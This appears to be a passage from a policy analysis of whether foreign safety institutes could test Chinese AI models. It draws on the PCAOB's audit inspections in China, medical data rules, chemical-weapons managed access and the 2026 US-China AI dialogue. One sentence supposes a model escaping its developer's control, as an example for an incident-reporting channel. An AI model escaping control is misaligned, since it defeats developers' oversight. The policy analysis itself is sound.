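The PCAOB sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks between September and November 2022. The team was more than twice the usual size and stayed about three weeks longer than usual. It inspected two firms, KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong.

The inspectors began with five audits and added three as they learned more about the firms' work. They deliberately included kinds of audit that China had kept from them, such as those of large state-owned companies. The Congressional Research Service had warned that China might block inspections of these audits.

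The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (December 2022) on the inspections explains how the board tested the agreement. The inspectors read thousands of pages in Hong Kong and asked for copies in two batches, one halfway through the fieldwork and one at the end. The Chinese authorities met both deadlines. According to the PCAOB, they didn't withhold or redact anything, and they arranged every interview it requested.

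The PCAOB was also investigating possible violations. The CSRC began helping with document requests in April, months before the agreement. The PCAOB gave the CSRC a list of witnesses on 22 August and finished taking their testimony on 11 November. On 15 December the PCAOB withdrew its 2021 finding, which ended the immediate threat of delisting. Xinhua reported that the CSRC welcomed the decision.

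In reports published in May 2023, the inspectors found serious deficiencies in all four audits they reviewed at KPMG Huazhen and three of the four at PwC. A deficiency was serious if the PCAOB's staff believed the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. This does not mean the companies' accounts were false, and the PCAOB said it had found similar problems in its first inspections in other countries.

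Inspectors found serious problems in seven of eight audits, which would be very unlikely if they had seen only harmless papers. This is good evidence that Chinese officials did not reduce the inspections to a formality, though companies may still have withheld information from their auditors.

### Access since 2023

In February 2023 the CSRC, the finance ministry and the state secrecy and archives authorities issued new confidentiality rules for Chinese companies that list abroad. The rules took effect on 31 March. Some material must stay confidential, and some documents need approval in China before they go to a foreign regulator, according to *Legal Analysis on the Application of New Rules on Confidentiality and Files* (Mok, 2023). Foreign inspections take place through a "cross-border regulatory cooperation mechanism", according to Digital Policy Alert.

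These rules made the new arrangement more secure. The older rules required Chinese authorities to do most of the on-site inspection and foreign regulators to rely on the results. Davis Polk notes that the CSRC had already dropped this requirement from its April 2022 draft. The government therefore changed the rules for this one field and left the general data laws unchanged.

The PCAOB has used its access to punish auditors. In July 2025 it revoked the registration of Centurion ZD, a Hong Kong firm, over its work for Luckin Coffee and two other companies. The firm and its only partner also agreed to a $75,000 fine, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025).

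American officials are not fully satisfied with the agreement. SEC chair Paul Atkins told a Senate committee in February 2026 that the PCAOB's new members would look into suspicions that China was gaming it (Roland, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, 2026). He said they would check whether there was "robust access by competent auditors" (Bloomberg Tax, *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins*, 2026).

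In October 2026 the PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China, the first visit by a head of the board. He watched his inspectors work in Shanghai and met the chairman of the CSRC and a vice minister of finance in Beijing. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that the American side said it would not lower its standards for inspections in China and that lasting full access remained the key to cooperation. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) describes the visit as part of an effort to keep the 2022 agreement going.

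In 2022 China required the inspectors to work from Hong Kong, which the Congressional Research Service saw as a way to keep them at a distance. In 2026 they were working on the mainland.

### Drug factories and medical data

An inspector at a drug factory reads production records, questions staff and takes away copies, much as a safety tester might at an AI developer. After the revised Anti-Espionage Law took effect in July 2023, some German inspectors reportedly refused to travel to Chinese drug factories because they feared arrest. A foreign institute's staff could refuse for the same reason, even if the developer and the Chinese government had both invited them. The PCAOB was also concerned about its inspectors' safety. In its December 2022 announcement, its chair at the time thanked the American embassy in Beijing and the consulate in Hong Kong for helping to keep them safe.

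Medical data are subject to more controls than most other data. A foreign drug regulator that wants to check a Chinese trial's results may need individual patients' records, which are sensitive personal information. If the trial collected genetic material or data, the rules on human genetic resources, in force since July 2019, also apply. Several authorities share control over exports, including the CAC, the National Health Commission, ethics committees and provincial governments.

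According to *Balancing openness and control* (Thibaut, 2026), publicly disclosed approvals and joint cancer research show that data can leave China, but usually only if the foreign side has a strong Chinese partner and stays in contact with regulators. The project may also need to do some of its computing in China and pass a formal ethics review. The paper calls this "managed openness". It cites a January 2023 Caixin report that a cancer collaboration was the first project approved to transfer data overseas under the new regime.

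Some foreign organisations have backed away. Thibaut also cites a Reuters report of April 2025 that China's data rules had led major European research funders to pause. Others can leave the data where they are, and Thibaut recommends several methods for this:

- *Federated learning:* each hospital trains a shared model on its own patients' data and sends out only the changes to the model.
- *Trusted research environments:* outside researchers analyse data inside a secure system and do not take the records home.
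- *Synthetic data:* researchers use artificial records that resemble the real ones statistically.

The first two could help with AI testing, because they bring the analysis to the data. A tester could send a program to search a developer's chat logs for signs of misuse and receive only the totals. Synthetic logs would be much less useful, because they would omit any unexpected kind of misuse that the developer hadn't already noticed.

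The Chinese government is now relaxing some of the genetic rules. In May 2026 the National Health Commission published draft rules that would define genetic resources more narrowly and let ethics committees replace some security approvals for lower-risk research. Large genomic datasets would stay under tight control. No delisting threat prompted this draft. According to Thibaut, the government wants its drug and biotechnology industries to be competitive and to take part in international trials, so it opens channels that help them do so.

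### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Arms-control inspectors face a similar conflict between verification and secrecy. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which China ratified in 1997, a member can demand a "challenge inspection" of almost any site in another member's territory. The host must admit the inspectors, but a procedure called managed access lets it protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

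The treaty allows the host to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers, among other measures. The host can also restrict sample analysis to checking for chemicals relevant to the treaty, and ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings instead of visiting them all. If the host withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it is complying.

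A secure facility that re-runs parts of a training run and reports only a pass or a fail would follow the same principle. This suits checking compliance with a limit on computation, which has a definite answer, better than general safety testing, where testers often do not know in advance what they are looking for.

China has hosted routine inspections of its chemical industry under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it does not object to foreign inspectors in principle. However, no member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so there is no record of how China would use managed access in one. China agreed to inspections when it joined the treaty, and no comparable treaty covers AI.

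### What made access possible, and would it work for AI?

The PCAOB's chair said in 2022 that access was possible only because of the delisting law. She had a reason to praise Congress, but the history supports her claim. The 2013 and 2016 agreements were made without the threat of delisting and achieved little. The 2022 agreement was made 20 months after the law and worked. The Congressional Research Service also thought the law had probably prompted China to agree.

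No safety institute can make a comparable threat. The American and British institutes can publish a critical report or complain that a developer refused to cooperate. The EU AI Office can fine a developer, but each fine would affect one company, while the delisting law threatened more than 160 at once. Banning a model would also do little if people could still download its weights.

Enforcement powers give a foreign tester leverage, but they can also bring it under China's ban on giving data to foreign law-enforcement bodies. The ban very likely covers the PCAOB, because it fines and bars auditors, but may not cover a purely technical institute.

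**Regulators as partners.** When Congress passed the delisting law, the PCAOB and the CSRC had been dealing with each other for years, and it was clear which Chinese authority could approve a transfer. For AI, nobody has settled which authority that would be, and Cory found no publicly documented direct contact between the CAC and any American government agency. The American and Chinese governments would first have to use their new AI dialogue to decide who is responsible.

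The part of the audit arrangement that an AI agreement could copy most easily is the use of Chinese officials as intermediaries. A Chinese regulator could collect a developer's test reports, check them for secrets and pass them to the foreign institute. The institute would have to accept that Chinese officials knew exactly what it had asked for. It might also learn less from interviews if an official were in the room. Weaker interviews would matter more here than in an audit. An auditor's working papers already show most of what went wrong, but an engineer may be the only person who can explain why a company ignored a worrying test result.

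Holding inspections in Hong Kong did not avoid the law. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Data Security Law also restricts transfers from the mainland to Hong Kong, so the Chinese authorities still had to clear the audit papers. Moving unreleased model weights there would probably also be a technology export. It makes more sense for testers to go to the developer, as the PCAOB's inspectors now go to Shanghai.

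The PCAOB can keep whatever it needs from its inspections, but China is unlikely to allow a foreign institute testing AI models to do the same. A competitor who stole a model's weights would have the product itself, whereas audit papers only describe a company's past accounts. A "view only" procedure is more realistic, with the institute's programs running on the developer's servers.

Internal test results and the records of a finished training run are the closest AI equivalents of audit papers, because they too describe past work. The audit case is a useful precedent for them, though less so for very detailed training logs.

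The first inspections took nine weeks, and witnesses finished testifying almost twelve weeks after the PCAOB named them. That delay hardly matters when the audit is already a year old. Outside testers of a new model may have about a week before its release, so a similar arrangement would suit checks on past training runs much better than pre-release tests.

An AI agreement could also copy the PCAOB's practice of checking samples of auditors' work instead of auditing Chinese companies itself. A Chinese organisation could test a developer's models, and a foreign institute could then choose some of the tests, read the records and question the testers, without ever needing the weights. The institute would depend on the Chinese testers keeping honest and thorough records, but the PCAOB's inspections show that a second check can find many problems, even at firms with names as well known as KPMG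 and PwC.

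## Are the laws the real obstacle, or is it political will?

Political decisions probably matter more than the laws for the most valuable kinds of access, such as unreleased weights and inspections of training runs. The laws matter more to the engineers and managers who would hand over documents, because they risk punishment if they misjudge what they may share. Each side also distrusts the other. An American developer would face some similar limits if a Chinese institute asked to test its models, and new talks between the two governments have not produced a public agreement on testing.

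### Do companies refuse before any official does?

The European Union Chamber of Commerce in China has complained for years that companies cannot tell which of their data are "important". In August 2024 the EU and China set up a channel to discuss European companies' difficulties in exporting non-personal data. Even ordinary manufacturers with Chinese lawyers evidently find the rules hard to apply.

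In his essay *The Anaconda in the Chandelier* (2002), the China scholar Perry Link argued that a vague threat frightens more people than a precise one and makes each of them give up a wider range of activities. Link was writing about political censorship, but a manager at an AI company is in a similar position. Suppose she sees a 2% chance that officials will later object to a test report she sent to London. She could face a fine or an espionage investigation, while the test earns her company nothing, so even a small risk is a good reason to refuse.

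German inspectors reportedly stayed away from Chinese drug factories, although no official had turned them back. According to one start-up founder, some AI companies were similarly cautious about expanding abroad because they had to guess where the legal limits were.

Chinese developers accept legal uncertainty when they have something to gain. Alibaba published model weights in 2023, when the export catalogue could still have covered almost any chatbot. A company that needed a foreign safety test to win customers might take a similar legal risk. Vague laws therefore seem to deter cooperation mainly where a company has little reason to cooperate. This is hard to check, because a company that quietly declines a request leaves no public record of its reasons.

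### Does access depend on what Beijing wants?

In *High Wire* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that Chinese regulators follow the top leadership, tolerating a great deal while the leaders want growth and rushing to punish companies when the leaders' priorities change. If she is right, a foreign tester can better predict how regulators will act from the leadership's current priorities than from the wording of the Data Security Law.

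The audit agreement is the best evidence for this view. American inspectors got complete files in 2022, although the Data Security Law had not changed, because the Chinese government wanted its companies to stay on American stock exchanges. The CAC also loosened its rules on data exports in 2024 without any change to the laws themselves. In the Manus case, the government blocked a purchase without naming the law it had applied.

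Officials can also refuse access without any instruction from Beijing. A provincial official who approves a transfer to a British institute may be blamed if something leaks, but is unlikely to be credited if the institute finds a dangerous flaw. If the leadership says nothing, the effect is therefore much the same as a refusal. An institute would need somebody senior to say that foreign testing is welcome, and general statements in favour of AI safety may not be enough.

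Political support would not remove every legal problem. The developer would still need users' consent to export their logs, and a full security assessment would take too long for most pre-release tests.

### Is the distrust mutual?

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, warned that distrust between the U.S. and Chinese governments could hinder cooperation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). He suggested starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group expects substantive results only once the two sides trust each other more, as Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

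There is plenty of evidence of American distrust. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by collecting their outputs. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation groundless. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that in the same month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI talks, warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race.

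Chinese officials also have reason to suspect that safety work can serve other purposes. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials have defended talks on AI safety on the grounds that they give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument may persuade sceptics in Congress, but an official in Beijing could use it to keep American testers out.

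China's initial absence from the network of safety institutes is weak evidence of distrust. Western governments had been willing to include China in the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, which it signed in Britain in November 2023, and when the network started a year later, China had no national safety institute to represent it. It has had a body for that role since February 2025 but remains outside the network, which is better evidence of distrust.

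Distrust between Washington and Beijing does not fully explain the barriers to foreign testing. If it were the main obstacle, institutes from countries on better terms with China should already have more access to unreleased Chinese models. No such access is publicly known, although these institutes may not have asked for it.

### Could a Chinese institute test an American model?

The US Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, which implements Executive Order 14117, took effect on 8 April 2025. It applies to six "countries of concern", including China. American companies may not sell or license bulk sensitive data about Americans to Chinese organisations. American companies may give Chinese suppliers, employees or investors access to most such data only if the companies meet federal security requirements. Data count as bulk if they cover more than 10,000 people's health or finances,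 or more than 100 people's genomes. For basic identifiers, such as names linked to account numbers, the threshold is 100,000 people.

Unlike China's personal information law, the rule also covers anonymised data. A developer in San Francisco could not sell chat logs containing health details of more than 10,000 Americans to an institute in Beijing, even if the logs were anonymised.

In other ways the American rule is looser than Chinese law. It targets commercial deals, so it probably would not stop a research transfer that involved no payment or other benefit. It also excludes information already widely available to the public, which covers much of the web data in a training set. But a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, so American engineers also have reason to be careful.

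The US Commerce Department controls exports of unpublished software and technology. In January 2025 it issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same number that appears in China's October 2026 draft. It abandoned the rule in May 2025. In June 2026 it made a temporary request that Anthropic bar foreign nationals from two models. This went further than the Chinese draft, which does not restrict API access. Taken literally, the request would also have shut out British testers.

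The department can tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular export, much as a Chinese ministry can privately notify a company that its files are important data. The department also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. In March 2025 it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of China's leading AI research institutes.

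The table applies these rules to a Chinese institute that wants the five kinds of access.

| Kind of access | American law | Other obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Query access | Generally lawful, unless the government restricts the particular model | OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China |
| Weight access | Free for published weights; a licence for unpublished weights if the institute is on the Entity List or the department has demanded one | The best American models are closed |
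| Internal test results | Usually lawful, with the same exceptions | The developer may fear helping a competitor |
| Training data and user logs | The bulk-data rule restricts commercial transfers; communications law may also protect chat logs | Trade secrets and users' privacy |
| Inspection of a training run | No general ban, but showing controlled technology to a Chinese visitor counts as an export even inside the United States | Visas, site security and the developer's consent |

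American law is most like the Chinese draft in its treatment of unpublished weights. It is more permissive about documents, because it has no general equivalent of China's ban on giving stored data to foreign law-enforcement bodies. It is clearer and stricter about foreigners who look at technology without taking a copy, whereas the status of such visits under Chinese law remains uncertain.

The biggest practical difference is that a British or American institute can easily query most Chinese models, while a Chinese institute cannot query the best American ones without breaking the companies' terms. OpenAI blocked API access from China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. Beijing is partly responsible for this separation, since it blocks ChatGPT's website.

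Chip controls also limit what a Chinese institute can test. In November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An institute with too few chips would struggle to run a very large model even if it had the weights.

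### The Chinese government's case

The Chinese government presents its data laws as an ordinary use of sovereignty. Its Global Data Security Initiative (2020) states that countries should respect each other's jurisdiction over data, and should not obtain data in another country through companies or individuals without that country's permission. On this principle, a foreign government that wants a developer's files should ask the Chinese state, because going directly to the developer would bypass the authority responsible for protecting the data.

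The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, gives all countries an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes using technological monopolies to cut off supplies and forming exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development. From this viewpoint, it is unfair for the United States to expect to inspect Chinese models while it restricts China's access to chips and keeps its own models out of China.

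In September 2026 Xi told President Trump that the two countries should each develop their strengths instead of guarding against each other, according to Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026). He also called for continued talks on AI's risks and benefits and joint efforts to prevent its misuse. This does not rule out foreign testing, but it suggests that Beijing would expect to benefit in return, for example through access to an American model or fewer restrictions on chips.

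Some American statements make the Chinese complaint about inequality easier to understand. In May 2026 Bessent said he doubted there would be talks if China were ahead in AI. He wanted to put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the rules and then spread them worldwide, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. A Chinese official could reasonably take this as an invitation to accept rules Washington had already written.

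But the sovereignty argument also supports foreign testers. Under the 2023 initiative, companies that provide AI abroad should respect the sovereignty of the countries they serve and obey their laws. Britain could therefore argue that a Chinese chatbot with British users is partly Britain's business. In China, developers must already assess the security of many public chatbots and file them with the CAC before launch. If other countries have equal rights, they can ask for similar checks on the models their citizens use.

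### Which institutions could carry cooperation?

The China AI Safety and Development Association began work in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit. It brings together existing organisations, including Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes its main role as representing China in international AI discussions. Unlike the British institute, it is not a government testing laboratory.

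The association's members have technical experts who could design joint tests with foreign institutes. But the association cannot approve exports of data or technology, and the academy's place on the Entity List would complicate any exchange of unpublished American software.

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with a headquarters planned in Shanghai. China presents it chiefly as a way to share the benefits of AI with developing countries. It could also host shared testing, and the October 2026 draft would give the organization's members easier licences for some purposes. But the United States seems unlikely to join, since Trump rejected global AI regulation in November (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

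The US-China AI dialogue is the most direct route between the two governments. They held the first round in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month they agreed to continue it and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council "in November 2026".

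Holding the dialogue within the trade talks has an advantage for testers: MOFCOM, which runs the export catalogue, takes part in the talks and could help settle which Chinese authority should handle a request for access. But the arrangement also makes it easier for either side to trade safety tests for concessions on tariffs or chips, and to suspend the tests when a trade dispute gets worse.

The incident channel requires much less trust. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the two sides only have to recognise that they share certain vulnerabilities. If a model escaped its developer's control, one government could warn the other without revealing the model's weights or training data, but the other government could not use the channel to check the warning. The two sides have not said publicly who will staff the channel or which incidents they must report.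 Lim and Kok also mention a discouraging precedent from 1999, when American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

### Did the November round take place?

There is no public confirmation that pre-release testing was discussed. On 10 November Bessent said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This is the clearest sign that pre-release testing was on the American agenda. EconoTimes noted a week later that China's public summary did not mention it and that neither government had announced a date.

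A person close to the Chinese negotiators said that the September talks had been short of time and that China and the United States planned to work on specific issues in November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* by the CCTV-linked account Yuyuan Tantian. The article suggested a common grading of AI risks, detailed rules for reporting incidents, and a wider international framework as topics, but not access to each other's models. A common definition of a serious risk would still help testers, because institutes that disagree about what is dangerous will also disagree about what to test.

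Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met on 19 November, but the Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), mentions neither a separate round of the dialogue nor model testing. It says that Xi called for more communication to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, and that Trump wanted more cooperation in areas including "super intelligence". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum guardrails, but the Chinese account does not use that phrase.

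The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne reports. This is a significant commitment, but it does not require either country to let the other examine a model.

On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the next round as due that month. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), he argued that the two countries should now discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, since an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. No separate round seems to have been announced by early December. The governments may have met privately, but there is no public evidence that they discussed access to models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

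### What evidence would settle the question?

The explanations lead to different predictions about how Chinese developers and officials would respond to particular requests or changes.

| Event | If the laws deter companies | If officials decide case by case | If mutual distrust is the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A British institute asks for API access with the filters off, which needs no export licence | The developer is much more willing than it would be to share weights | The developer asks officials and follows their wishes | The developer refuses, or Beijing wants similar access in return |
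| The ministries expressly exempt safety tests from licensing | Developers soon share more | They share more only if officials also encourage it | American institutes see little change |
| Singapore and the United States make identical requests | Both get the same answer | The answers depend on what Beijing wants from each country | Singapore gets more access |
| The United States lets a Chinese institute test an unreleased American model | Little changes | China responds only if the exchange serves its interests | China becomes more willing to offer the same |

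The API request would be the easiest to try. If a developer refused it, a ban on exporting weights could not be the reason, although fear of the espionage law still might be. The institute could reduce that fear by starting with harmless questions, and could then see whether the developer became less willing as the questions became more sensitive.

If Beijing answered testing requests from Singapore and the United States differently, that would be good evidence against a purely legal explanation. It would be less useful for separating official discretion from mutual distrust, since Beijing may treat Singapore better for either reason. An American offer of access would help more with that. If China accepted the offer but gave nothing comparable in return, it would be harder to blame its refusals on unequal treatment.

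It would also help if institutes published records of failed requests, including what they asked for, who refused and the reason given. Outsiders could then see whether company lawyers or government officials usually made the decision. A refusal from a lawyer within two days would suggest that the law had deterred the company. If the company agreed and then withdrew after talking to a ministry, official discretion would be the more likely explanation.
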